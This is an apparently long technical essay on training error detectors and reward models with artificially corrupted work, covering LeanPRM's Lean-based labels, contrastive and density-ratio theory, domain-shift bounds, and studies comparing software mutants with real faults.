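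Another call to Claude Sonnet 4 therefore determined whether each candidate was wrong, and how, by comparing the altered statement with its original and classifying the error again. This left 52,521 candidates. Experts judged 78 percent of the original injections and 86 percent of the second-stage outputs to be right, although the second figure also covers the location, explanation and correction. In a separate sample of 200 finished examples, 98 percent had the right error type. That is encouraging, but the same model wrote and checked the errors, so it may have missed some of the same problems at both stages.

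The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, a general model with 8 billion parameters. Its F1 score for spotting flawed statements on held-out examples rose from 0.833 to 0.881. That is only slightly better than flagging every statement, which would score about 0.855 because three quarters of the test statements are flawed. Its F1 score for naming the error type improved more, from 0.155 to 0.709.

On the natural errors in ConsistencyCheck, training raised F1 only from 0.565 to 0.596, while GPT-5-mini scored 0.740 without special training. On EPLA, another set of natural errors, the trained model did slightly worse than the untrained one. The weak results may be partly due to the base rate, since only about a third of the statements in ConsistencyCheck are flawed. Still, training on injected errors with mostly accurate labels did little to improve detection of natural ones.

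### LeanPRM's mislabeled proofs

Labels on natural errors need checking too. In *LeanPRM* (October 2026), Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues used Lean to label mistakes that nobody had planted. They gave language models, mostly Claude Sonnet 5, about 17,800 theorems to prove. The models wrote each step both as a sentence of ordinary mathematics and as a line of Lean. They couldn't see whether Lean accepted the line, because with that feedback they would have repaired their mistakes or given up.

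Lean then checked the formal lines in order. Sentences before the first failure were labeled "correct", and the failing sentence and all later ones were labeled "incorrect". A second model used Lean's error message to classify the failure as a mathematical error or only a coding error. If it was only a coding error, the model had one attempt to fix it.

To test the labels, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 read 100 proofs without the labels and name the first wrong step. It gave a usable answer for 99. It disputed one of the 52 proofs labeled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labeled incorrect. This can happen when a Lean line cites a true fact in a form that the installed library doesn't accept, as one proof from this pool did with the fact that $x - y$ divides $x^m - y^m$.

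A second audit traced much of the mislabeling to four classes of failure, such as citing a theorem in the wrong form or asking an automated tool to prove more than it can. Opus 5 judged 77 to 93 percent of the flagged steps in these classes to be sound. The researchers removed every proof whose first failure belonged to one of these classes, which left 6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect proofs, with 152,005 labeled steps.

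The repair is incomplete. In each of the two largest remaining classes, unjustified assumptions and invalid bounds, Opus 5 judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound. These classes probably account for about half of the remaining incorrect proofs. If Opus 5 is right, then counting only these two classes, around a fifth of all the "incorrect" proofs have a misplaced first error or no error at all.

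The data was still useful. The researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-4B in the same way, one on LeanPRM and one on the human step labels from Lightman and colleagues. Each benchmark below uses a different measure, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Human labels | LeanPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out LeanPRM proofs | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
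| IMO-GradingBench (olympiad-level proofs graded by people) | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench (specific weaknesses of process reward models) | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

The first row is the weakest evidence, because those proofs and labels came from the same pipeline as the training data. The gains are large on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench, which rely on human judgments. Those gains may come more from training on proofs than from Lean's labels, since the human-labeled training data covers shorter problems with a final answer. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not compare sources of labels on the same proofs.

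ProcessBench also uses short solutions, and it counts a missing justification as an error only if the solution's validity depends on it. The researchers suspect that this difference in labeling explains most of the gap, but they haven't tested it. When the LeanPRM detector chose among 16 attempts at each olympiad problem, it picked a correct proof 35.9 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for a random choice.

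### Traces of the edit

A detector can learn shortcuts even from correctly labeled examples. The comments pointing out bugs in Meta's code are an extreme case. Another example is a LeanPRM proof that required finding arbitrarily large numbers with a certain property. One step used the number 1, and the text described that step as "the weak point of this attempted construction".

Lexical filters remove text that contains telltale words. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues regenerated any proof whose prose mentioned Lean or its tools, and dropped incorrect proofs whose failing step contained phrases such as "unjustified" or "does not follow". The second filter removed 55.2 percent of the incorrect proofs generated by an earlier method, but only 2.3 percent of those the model wrote without feedback. It catches only the phrases on its list, so it missed the "weak point" proof.

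Style, length and subject can also reveal the label. *UNMASK* (2026), on shortcuts in text classifiers, defines a data artifact as an attribute $a$ that changes the probability of a label $y$:

$$P(Y = y \mid A = a) \neq P(Y = y)$$

In LeanPRM, the collection that a theorem came from is such an attribute. Overall, 40 percent of the proofs are incorrect, but the figure is 75 percent for one of the two main collections and 6 percent for the other. A detector that used only the collection would be right about 84 percent of the time on these two. LeanPRM therefore repeated examples of the rarer label within each collection until the two labels were equally common. This removes the imbalance, but a few hundred incorrect proofs from the second collection appear about 17 times each, so a detector might memorize them.

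Rule-based edits can leave narrower traces. *FormalRx* also trained a detector on simple edits to the same seeds, such as changed constants and negated equalities. This detector caught only 5 percent of the flawed statements in the test set, and the paper concludes that it had learned to spot surface signs of those edits. The test favored the paper's own method, though, because the test errors came from the same operator as that method's training data.

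Rewriting the correct solutions too makes signs of editing less useful for telling them apart from the corrupted ones. A language model that writes the corrupted version can also rewrite the correct one, making a similar number of changes without adding an error. For algebra, *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) lists edits that keep a solution valid, such as adding the same term to both sides of an equation or multiplying both sides by a nonzero constant. The benchmark uses these edits to test whether models mistake unusual solutions for wrong ones, but the edited solutions would also make good training examples of correct work. To address a similar problem with images, *Self-Supervised Feature Learning by Learning to Spot Artifacts* (2018) describes corrupting images and then repairing their fine texture, so that a classifier couldn't detect the damage from texture alone.

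A detector can also exploit having seen another version of a test solution during training, by comparing the two from memory. *FormalRx* split its examples at random and does not mention keeping versions of the same statement together. Each seed has about three corrupted versions, so with 80 percent of examples in training, a test example has roughly a 99 percent chance ($1 - 0.2^3$) of having another version of the same statement in the training set. Shu and colleagues likewise divided 3,302 pairs of Java methods at random, although the pairs came from only 19 programs. LeanPRM's split is safer because it assigns whole theorems to training or testing and treats theorems that differ only in their names as the same theorem.

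A developer can look for remaining traces of the corruption by training a simple classifier on features unrelated to correctness, such as length, word frequencies or punctuation. OpenAI has trained classifiers to predict whether someone tampered with an answer. If the simple classifier beats chance on new sources, the corruption has left traces, and the developer can start looking for the cause in the examples it classifies correctly with the most confidence. If it doesn't, a larger detector may still find a trace that the simple one missed.

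## What a detector learns from correct and corrupted pairs

A detector learns to tell whether an item came from a collection of correct work or a collection of corrupted work, without being given a definition of correctness. The best possible solution to that task has a simple mathematical form, which helps explain why a detector can do well on injected errors and badly on natural ones.

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a piece of work $x$ in the correct collection and $q(x)$ its probability in the corrupted one. Half of the training examples come from each. The detector outputs $D(x)$, its estimate of the probability that $x$ is correct. The usual loss is $-\log D(x)$ if $x$ is correct and $-\log(1-D(x))$ if it is corrupted, so confident mistakes are expensive. Leaving out a constant factor of one half, $x$ adds this much to the average loss:

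$$-p(x)\log D(x) - q(x)\log(1-D(x))$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives the best output:

$$\frac{p(x)}{D(x)} = \frac{q(x)}{1-D(x)}, \quad \text{so} \quad D(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

The logarithm of the odds is then

$$\log\frac{D(x)}{1-D(x)} = \log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

This score is positive if $x$ is more common in the correct collection, negative if it is more common in the corrupted one, and zero if it is equally common in both. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes, 2022) describes this kind of training as learning the difference between the data and a reference.

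A developer would prefer a comparison with natural errors. If $n(x)$ is the probability of $x$ among naturally flawed work, the detector's score splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \log\frac{p(x)}{n(x)} + \log\frac{n(x)}{q(x)}$$

The first part is the score the developer wants. The second is the mistake from training on injected errors, and it is zero only where injected and natural errors are equally common.

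For example, some solutions divide both sides of an equation by an unknown, which is valid only if the unknown can't be zero. Suppose 2 percent of correct solutions and 8 percent of naturally flawed ones do this. A detector trained on natural errors using only this feature would give such a solution a score of $\log(2/8) \approx -1.39$, or a 20 percent chance of being correct. But operators that change only signs and constants don't affect these divisions, so 2 percent of the corrupted solutions contain them too. A detector trained on those solutions would give a score of $\log(2/2) = 0$, having learned nothing from the division.

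If a kind of error appears in neither collection, $p$ and $q$ are both zero and the loss doesn't constrain the score. *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2012) notes a similar limit on learning a distribution by comparison. If the data are all positive numbers and the reference data are all negative, comparing them can't reveal how the positive numbers are distributed. A detector will still score an unfamiliar error, but the score depends on how the detector generalizes from work that looks similar.

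### Pairs and the reward-model loss

Developers usually train reward models on pairs of answers. The Bradley-Terry model, which Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe as common practice, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that the first answer is better. With $r(x^+)$ the score of the original and $r(x^-)$ the score of its corrupted copy, the loss is

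$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x^+)-r(x^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.13 if the original is ahead by 2, and 2.13 if it is behind by 2.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the correct and corrupted solutions, so adding 10 points to the score of every answer to one problem leaves it unchanged. The detector can still be used to choose among answers to the same problem, since, as Sun and Shen point out, a reward model only needs to rank them correctly. But this is a problem for a monitor that raises an alarm below a fixed score, because the same score may mean different things on different problems.

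Near-identical pairs also remove many misleading clues. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, $r(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$. The difference within a pair is

$$w \cdot \big(\phi(x^+)-\phi(x^-)\big)$$

A correct solution and its corrupted copy have the same topic and notation and nearly the same length. These features cancel or nearly cancel when one solution's features are subtracted from the other's, so training has little effect on their weights. An ordinary classifier trained on both versions also benefits, because each topic is equally common among correct and corrupted solutions. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) reports that text classifiers trained on minimally edited pairs seem to rely less on irrelevant words.

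The drawback is that the detector has to explain the label using only the differences between the two solutions, which include any trace of the edit. In the pass-mark function, the change from `>=` to `>` is meant to teach the detector about the boundary case. But if the operator only ever makes this change, the rule "`>` is worse than `>=`" fits every pair just as well and is much easier to learn.

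Ceylan and Gutmann (2018), in *Conditional Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalised Models*, analyse this kind of training, in which every negative is an altered copy of a real example. Let $k(b \mid a)$ be the probability that the operator turns $a$ into $b$. Someone who sees both versions and knows how the operator works should give these log-odds that $a$ is the original:

$$\log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)} + \log\frac{k(b \mid a)}{k(a \mid b)}$$

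The first term describes the work, and the second describes the operator. If the operator is as likely to make an edit as to reverse it, the second term is zero. If it never makes the reverse edit, the term is infinite, and the direction of the change alone identifies the original. Ceylan and Gutmann include the second term in their loss, so the learned score doesn't have to account for it. The reward-model loss omits this term, so the score also reflects which edits the operator tends to make.

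Those habits can be subtle. Suppose a language model that rewrites steps adds the word "clearly" in 9 percent of pairs and removes it in 3 percent. A reward model that used only that word would do best by subtracting $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ from the score of any answer that contains it, whether or not the answer is right.

Developers can limit these traces when they write the corruption prompt. One prompt in *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) requires corrupted summaries to be grammatical and within 10 percent of the original's length. Another, for translations, requires only a paraphrase at the lowest damage level, so the editor has also rewritten some of the sound examples.

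Developers can also look for shortcuts during training. *DynaCF* (2026) describes a method that changes only the surface of the answers in a pair, checks whether the reward model's preference shifts, and gives the pair less weight if it shifts a lot.

Harmless edits make a detector more likely to learn shortcuts, because neither solution in the pair is better. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested an extreme version of this by randomly swapping labels in a set of human preferences. With half of them swapped, the labels carried no information, but the reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.39 with answer length, compared with 0.16 for clean labels.

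### Choosing the negatives

The use of altered copies as negatives is older than modern language models. Smith and Eisner (2005), in *Contrastive Estimation*, trained a model to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, using unlabeled text and a dictionary of the possible labels for each word. The model learned to give each real sentence a higher probability than a "neighborhood" of slightly altered versions:

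$$\prod_i p\big(x_i \mid x_i \in N(x_i)\big)$$

Here $N(x_i)$ contains the sentence $x_i$ and its altered versions.

The choice of alteration made a large difference. With 96,000 words of training text, swapping neighboring words led to 74.7 percent accuracy on ambiguous words, while deleting a word gave 59.9 percent. The standard method, which uses no altered sentences, reached 60.9 percent. Smith and Eisner argue that deleting a word often does little damage, so the result is a poor negative example. Swapping words usually breaks the grammar but keeps the same words, so the model can't use vocabulary to tell the two sentences apart.

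They also compared each sentence with all possible sentences of the same length, which let the model use vocabulary. This method worked well with a complete dictionary. When they removed most of the information about rarer words and let the models use spelling instead, accuracy on all words fell from 87.1 to 76.9 percent. The same change lowered accuracy only from 88.7 to 88.1 percent when the comparison sentences were made by swapping words.

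The corruption operator determines which features the model has to learn, and it can also teach the model to ignore features that matter. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) demonstrates this with a linear model. If the edits never change a feature that affects the label, the model learns to ignore that feature as it would a stylistic one. The resulting classifier is sometimes worse than one trained without the edited pairs.

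In a dataset where every corruption is an arithmetic slip, for example, the original and corrupted solutions in each pair always cover the same cases. Checking for missing cases therefore never helps the detector tell them apart, so training does not reward it for checking.

Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, turned the comparison with artificial data into a general statistical method. To learn the data distribution $p$ itself, they trained a classifier to separate real data from artificial noise with a known distribution $q$. Adding $\log q$ to the classifier's score gives an estimate of $\log p$. In their later paper, they recommend noise that resembles the data, because a classifier can tell very different noise from the data without learning much about the data's structure.

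Using the fitted model to generate the noise for the next round also improved accuracy. In each round, the new model then learns mainly what the previous one had missed. Refill operators, which have a language model fill in a missing step, have a similar effect because the model's attempt already looks like correct work in most respects.

High accuracy on easy negatives can therefore be misleading. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) shows that a classifier can separate two sources almost perfectly and still estimate the ratio between them badly. In one test, both sources were bell curves with the same center, but one was a million times wider than the other. The classifier had only one parameter to learn, yet its estimate was still far off with 10,000 samples. Over the range tested, the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

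Rhodes and colleagues fixed this with a chain of intermediate datasets, training a classifier on each neighboring pair and multiplying the estimated ratios. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) argues that this creates a new problem, because each classifier then has to score items unlike those it was trained on. Rhodes and colleagues had noticed this mismatch but didn't find that it hurt their results. A detector trained on injected errors faces the same kind of mismatch when it scores natural ones.

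In machine learning, "hard negatives" are negatives that are difficult to tell from positives. *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (Robinson, Chuang and colleagues, 2020) studies them mostly in models that represent images as vectors. Training moves the vectors of two altered versions of the same image closer together and pushes away those of other images, the negatives. Robinson and colleagues start from the principles that a negative should really belong to a different class from the image and that the most useful negatives are those the model currently places close to it.

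Their method gives each candidate a weight of $e^{\beta s}$, where $s$ is the similarity of its vector to the image's vector and $\beta$ controls how strongly the method favors hard examples. It raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points over a standard method on one image collection and by 3 points on another, but made little difference on a third. On the first collection, it took 60 passes through the data to match the final accuracy that the standard method reached after 400.

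Raising $\beta$ further didn't always help, probably because many of the most similar images belonged to the same class and so were false negatives. When the researchers used the true classes to correct for this, accuracy rose with $\beta$ until it leveled off. Corrupted work has the same trade-off, because a small edit makes a hard negative but is also more likely to be harmless, as with the hardest pairs in Tampered ML. Checking the negatives therefore matters more when they are harder.

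### Slips and missing cases

Suppose there are only two kinds of error. A slip is a wrong sign, number or symbol, and a missing case is a possibility that the solution overlooks, such as $x = -3$ when $x^2 = 9$. A detector catches 95 percent of slips and 30 percent of missing cases. Slips are easy to inject, so they make up 90 percent of the injected errors, but only 20 percent of natural errors are slips. Recall on the injected test set is

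$$0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 30\% = 88.5\%$$

while recall in use is

$$0.2 \times 95\% + 0.8 \times 30\% = 43\%$$

The detector is the same in both calculations and only the mix of errors has changed. The mix can also lead a developer to pick the wrong improvement:

| Detector | Recall on slips | Recall on missing cases | Recall on injected test set | Recall in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 30% | 88.5% | 43% |
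| Better at slips | 100% | 30% | 93% | 44% |
| Better at missing cases | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 67% |

The second detector scores higher on the injected test set, although the third is much better in use. The developer could see this by measuring recall for each kind of error, and could predict the 43 percent in advance with a rough estimate of the natural mix of errors. That prediction assumes that natural errors are as easy to catch as injected ones. If the detector relies on traces of the edit, recall in use will be even lower.

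Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a general limit on how much worse a classifier can do when the data change. Let $S$ be the source, here the dataset with injected errors, and $T$ the target, here work with natural errors. For any detector $h$ in a family of possible detectors $H$, and leaving out a term for sampling error,

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \leq \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) + \lambda$$

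The left side is the detector's error rate in use, counting both missed errors and false alarms. The first term on the right is its error rate on the injected dataset, the only one of the three that developers routinely report.

The second term measures how much the datasets differ in ways this family of detectors can distinguish. Any two detectors in the family have a rate of disagreement on each dataset, and half of $d_{H\Delta H}$ is the largest gap between those two rates across all pairs of detectors.

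The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of error rates that any single detector can achieve on the two datasets. It is large when the datasets are labeled by different standards. For example, LeanPRM and ProcessBench differ on when a missing justification counts as an error, so no detector can fully match both sets of labels. Harmless edits mislabeled as errors also raise $\lambda$.

Suppose that in the example, half of the items in each dataset are sound and the detector wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound ones. Its error rate is then 8.25 percent on the injected dataset and 31 percent in use. Missing cases make up 5 percent of all items in the injected dataset and 40 percent in use, so two detectors that disagree on exactly the missing cases disagree 35 percentage points more often in use. If errors of the same kind look alike in both datasets, no pair of detectors can produce a larger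 gap. If the family also contains a perfect detector, $\lambda$ is zero and the bound is $8.25 + 35 = 43.25$ percent, compared with the true error rate of 31 percent.

The bound is often much looser than this. A large neural network can pick up almost any difference between two datasets, including differences that have nothing to do with errors. A harmless phrase in every item of one dataset and none of the other would bring the second term to 100 percent, making the bound uninformative. A large divergence is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the detector will fail.

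Ben-David and colleagues estimate the divergence between source and target data by training a classifier to tell the two apart. No one has to label the natural work as sound or flawed. If the classifier does well, the developer can inspect which features it relies on. The developer needs new operators if the kinds of error differ, or better editing if the wording does.

They also analyze training on a mixture, with weight $\alpha$ on labeled target data and $1-\alpha$ on source data. The possible gap between the mixed error rate and the error rate in use is at most

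$$(1-\alpha)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)+\lambda\right)$$

Giving natural errors half the weight therefore halves the largest possible gap. But if the developer has only a few dozen natural errors, weighting them heavily may make the detector overfit to them. So the best value of $\alpha$ depends on how many natural errors there are and how much the two datasets differ.

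## What software mutation testing shows about artificial faults

Software engineers have been comparing artificial faults with real ones since at least the 1990s, because mutation testing depends on the comparison. The method measures how good a program's tests are. A tool makes many mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on all of them. The tests catch a mutant if at least one of them passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share they catch, leaving out equivalent mutants, which no test can catch:

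$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants caught}}{\text{mutants made} - \text{equivalent mutants}}$$

Suppose the only test of the pass-mark function uses scores of 38, 60 and 72 with a pass mark of 50, and checks that the function returns 2. Starting the count at 1 gives 3, subtracting instead of adding gives −2, and changing `>=` to `<` gives 1, so the test catches all three mutants. Changing `>=` to `>` still gives 2, so that mutant survives and the mutation score is 75 percent. The surviving mutant shows the developer that a test with a score of exactly 50 is missing.

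DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward set out the two assumptions behind mutation testing in 1978. The first, the competent programmer hypothesis, is that programmers write nearly correct programs, so small changes can fix most bugs. The second, the coupling effect, is that tests that catch all the simple faults in a program will also catch more complex ones.

The first assumption is only partly true. *Mutations* (Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, 2014) analyzed changes to more than 5,000 open-source projects in C, Java, Python and Haskell. A typical bug fix involved three or four tokens (names, numbers or symbols), so most faults were small. But they seldom matched any standard mutation operator, most of which change a single token. These figures are approximate because the classifier used to pick out bug fixes was right only about 79 percent of the time. The paper also cites an older study of the typesetting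 program TeX, in which only 21 percent of 296 errors were single-token faults.

Mutants therefore don't look much like real faults. The case for using them depends on the second assumption, which is about how programs behave when they run.

### Coupling between mutants and real faults

A mutant is coupled to a real fault if tests that catch the mutant also catch the fault. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, looked for coupling in 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five Java programs. They made 230,000 mutants from the fixed versions. For each bug, they took a set of tests that missed it and added one test that exposed it. They counted the bug as coupled if the added test also caught mutants that the others had missed, which happened for 73 percent of the bugs.

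A new test can catch extra mutants because it runs code that earlier tests missed. Tests that reached new code caught an average of 28 extra mutants, and 94 percent of them caught at least one. Tests that reached no new code caught an average of two, and only 59 percent of them caught any. Most real faults therefore had mutants that behaved like them in some respect, but usually very few.

Just and colleagues examined the 95 uncoupled bugs by hand. Stronger versions of existing operators would have covered 25 of them, such as a bug where the programmer searched for the first dot in a name instead of the last. New operators would have covered another seven. For the other 63, they could think of no suitable operator. In 37 of these, the programmer had used a wrong or oversimplified algorithm. Another of the 63 bugs was in a program that checked whether either of two whole numbers was zero by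 testing `u * v == 0`. This test can fail because the product of two large numbers can overflow and come out as zero.

Google's results are similar. The company's system shows developers surviving mutants during code review, at most one per line. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) analyzed almost 15 million of these mutants from six years of use. The more often a file's developers had seen mutants, the more tests they wrote and the fewer new mutants survived. This wasn't a randomized experiment, but the researchers ruled out some other explanations, such as larger code changes.

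The data on those 15 million mutants show how developers respond to mutation testing, but not whether mutants resemble real bugs. To study that, Petrović and colleagues made almost 400,000 more mutants around 1,502 recent high-priority bugs. They counted a bug as coupled if at least one mutant survived the tests that had missed the bug but failed a test added with the fix. By this measure, 1,043 of the bugs (69 percent) were coupled. For 23 of 50 sampled uncoupled bugs, there was no obvious mutation operator that could have produced a coupled mutant. The researchers concluded that mutation testing helps check whether code implements an algorithm correctly, but not whether the algorithm is the right one.

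### Why a few mutants matter so much

Papadakis, Shin and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018). They sampled thousands of test suites for each of 299 faults in C and Java programs, and compared each suite's mutation score with whether it caught the real fault. Most of the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.75 across suites of all sizes, but they fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20 among suites of equal size. A large suite catches more mutants and more real faults because it contains more tests, and Just and colleagues had not controlled for suite size.

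High mutation scores were still useful. Papadakis and colleagues compared the top tenth of test suites, ranked by mutation score, with random suites of the same size. For faults where the difference was statistically significant, the top suites were more likely to catch the fault, by an average of 11 percentage points in Java and 46 in C. But the top suites were not significantly better for 93 of the 231 Java faults.

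The researchers also scored from 0 to 1 how closely each mutant's behavior matched the real fault's, based on which tests failed. Half of the faults had at least one mutant that scored 0.9 or more, but only about 1 percent of all mutants scored above 0.5.

Gay and Salahirad (2023), in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, used a stricter definition of coupling. A mutant was strongly coupled only if it made exactly the same tests fail as the real fault did, and for the same reasons. They used 31 operators to make 32,002 mutants for 144 faults, changing only the lines that each fault's fix had changed. Only 9.92 percent of the mutants were strongly coupled, but 74 of the faults (51 percent) had at least one such mutant. About a fifth of the mutants did not compile.

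| Study | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Just and colleagues | Faults whose exposing test catches extra mutants | 73% of 357 |
| Petrović and colleagues | Bugs with a mutant that only the fix's tests catch | 69% of 1,502 |
| Gay and Salahirad | Faults with a mutant that fails the same tests for the same reasons | 51% of 144 |
| Gay and Salahirad | Mutants that do so | 9.92% of 32,002 |
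| Papadakis and colleagues | Mutants with a similarity above 0.5 | About 1% |
| Papadakis and colleagues | Correlation of mutation score with fault detection, at equal suite size | About 0.05 to 0.20 |

These results are compatible. Three of the four studies used the same collection of Java bugs, Defects4J, so the results differ largely because the studies measured different things.

A small example shows how the results fit together. Suppose a program has one real fault and 100 mutants, and a single mutant behaves like the fault, so a test suite catches either both or neither. The fault is coupled, but only 1 percent of the mutants resemble it. If a suite's mutation score is $s$ and it is equally likely to catch any of the mutants, its chance of catching the fault is also $s$. The correlation between score and detection across many suites is then

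$$\frac{\sigma_s}{\sqrt{\bar{s}\,(1-\bar{s})}}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average score and $\sigma_s$ its standard deviation. If suites of every size have scores spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, the correlation is 0.58. If suites of one size all score between 75 and 85 percent, it is 0.07. Both figures fall within the ranges that Papadakis and colleagues found. Yet a suite that catches all 100 mutants is certain to catch the fault, which is why very high scores are still worth pursuing.

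### Mutants written by language models

Language models can make more varied mutants than fixed rules. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024) reports that language models' mutants had 1.75 times the real-bug detection rate of those from traditional methods, but were less reliable. About 76 percent of GPT-4o's mutants compiled, compared with 98 percent for the rule-based tool Major, and about 8 percent were duplicates, compared with none for Major.

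In *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) tried to make such mutants more realistic. Their system, SMART, gives a language model examples of real bug fixes from similar code. They also trained the model on 13,760 mutants coupled to real bugs. On 1,991 Java bugs, SMART's real-bug detection rate was 93 percent, compared with 58 percent for an earlier method. A bug counts as detected if a test that exposes it also catches at least one mutant, so the rate tends to rise with the number of mutants.

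The share of coupled mutants changed much less. On Defects4J, with the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, SMART produced 22,574 mutants, compared with 10,501 for the earlier method, but the coupled share rose only from 39.8 to 42.1 percent. With the smaller DeepSeek-Coder, the coupled share fell from 45.8 to 40.2 percent while the number of mutants grew sevenfold. Much of SMART's advantage probably comes from making more usable mutants. The coupled shares are far above Gay and Salahirad's 9.92 percent because Wang and colleagues count a mutant as coupled if at least one test that exposes the bug also catches the mutant.

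Language models can also write bugs that target gaps in a program's tests. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) gave five models short Python programs with their tests, and asked them to introduce a subtle bug that would pass those tests. A much larger set of hidden tests then checked whether the bug was real. On two benchmarks, 88 and 79 percent of the attempts passed the visible tests and failed at least one hidden test. The rates were 12 and 23 percent when the models couldn't see the tests, and 4 and 6 percent for a rule-based tool.

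This method takes few resources to make bugs that existing checks miss. But Kiele and colleagues didn't compare these bugs with ones programmers made by accident, so a high success rate doesn't show that they're realistic.

### Mutants in deep learning

In deep learning, a mutant is a faulty model. A tool can create one by altering the data or code before training, for example by changing some labels, or by altering the finished model, for example by shuffling its weights. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski compared both approaches in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025), using 86 real faults in training data and code. They trained each model five times because training is partly random.

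For every test input $t$, let $m(t)$ be the share of runs in which the original model classifies it correctly and the mutant doesn't, and let $f(t)$ be the same share for the real fault. The researchers measured coupling and similarity as

$$\text{coupling}=\frac{\sum_t \min(m(t),f(t))}{\sum_t m(t)}, \qquad \text{similarity}=\frac{\sum_t \min(m(t),f(t))}{\sum_t \max(m(t),f(t))}$$

Suppose a mutant always fails on 10 inputs and a real fault always fails on 50, with 6 in common. Coupling is 6/10, or 0.6, but similarity is only 6/54, or 0.11. A mutant can therefore be a good target for tests even if it imitates the real fault poorly.

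Mutants made before training had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest median similarity for 64, although ties counted in their favor. The median similarity for individual operators was only about 0.15 to 0.25. The advantage may come partly from the tool that altered data and code, because its operators were based on studies of real faults. The result is still some evidence for introducing a fault into the process that produces the work and letting the consequences follow, instead of damaging the finished product. Corrupting a step of a solution and recomputing the later steps follows the same principle.

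### From test suites to trained detectors

A test runs the program and checks the result, so it can catch the same fault however the code is written. Suppose a function loops through whole-number scores to find those at or above a pass mark of 50. A programmer could make it miss scores of 50 by writing `>` instead of `>=`, by adding 1 to the pass mark before the loop, or by adding a line that skips scores equal to the pass mark. A test that includes a score of 50 catches all three bugs. A detector that reads the code and has seen only the first kind of bug in training could learn to flag `>` and miss the other two.

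The coupling effect therefore doesn't apply to detectors. One test can catch both a simple fault and a complex one because both make the same output wrong. A detector has to learn what the two faults have in common, and training on simple faults may not require it to. The differences that Gopinath and colleagues found between mutants and real bug fixes matter little for a test, but they are visible to a detector that reads code.

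Developers also write most test suites before the mutants exist, so they can't tailor the tests to the tool that makes the mutants. Google's developers wrote tests in response to mutants, and could have written tests that caught only those mutants. But new mutants in the same files became less likely to survive, which suggests that the tests were more general, although the new mutants came from the same five operators. A detector trained on mutants has much more opportunity to learn patterns specific to the operators that made them.

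Mutation scores are also almost useless for estimating false alarms, because the tests in these studies pass on the correct program by design, whereas a detector can flag correct code. The 73 percent from Just and colleagues would be misleading even as an estimate of recall, since it is the share of faults with a coupled mutant, not the share that any particular test suite catches.

The findings about which bugs small edits miss are more useful to detector developers. Just et al. and Petrović et al. both found real bugs that no obvious mutation operator could imitate, often because the algorithm was wrong. A detector trained only on small edits would have no examples of such bugs in its training data, so the developer would have to test for them separately.

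The studies also suggest choosing operators by comparing their output with known natural errors, instead of just making more mutants. Gay and Salahirad found that dropping the operators with the weakest coupling would remove 81 percent of their mutants and still leave a varied set. One operator, which replaces a function's return value, produced 18,679 of the 32,002 mutants, so it would dominate a training set without such a filter. For a detector, the comparison with natural errors would have to cover how the errors look as well as which tests they fail.

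## Bug detectors trained on injected bugs

A learned bug detector reads code without running it, so it can check code that has no tests. Most such detectors have learned from injected bugs. Pradel and Sen (2018), in *DeepBugs*, trained three detectors for JavaScript, one each for swapped function arguments, wrong operators and wrong operands. To make buggy examples for the first, they took function calls from existing code, assumed these were correct, and swapped the arguments.

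The detectors rely on names. For example, the call `setTimeout(delay, fn)` is suspicious because `setTimeout` takes a function first and a delay second. DeepBugs represents each name as a vector based on the code around it, so names with similar uses, such as `length` and `count`, get similar vectors. This lets a detector recognize a swap even when the names are new to it.

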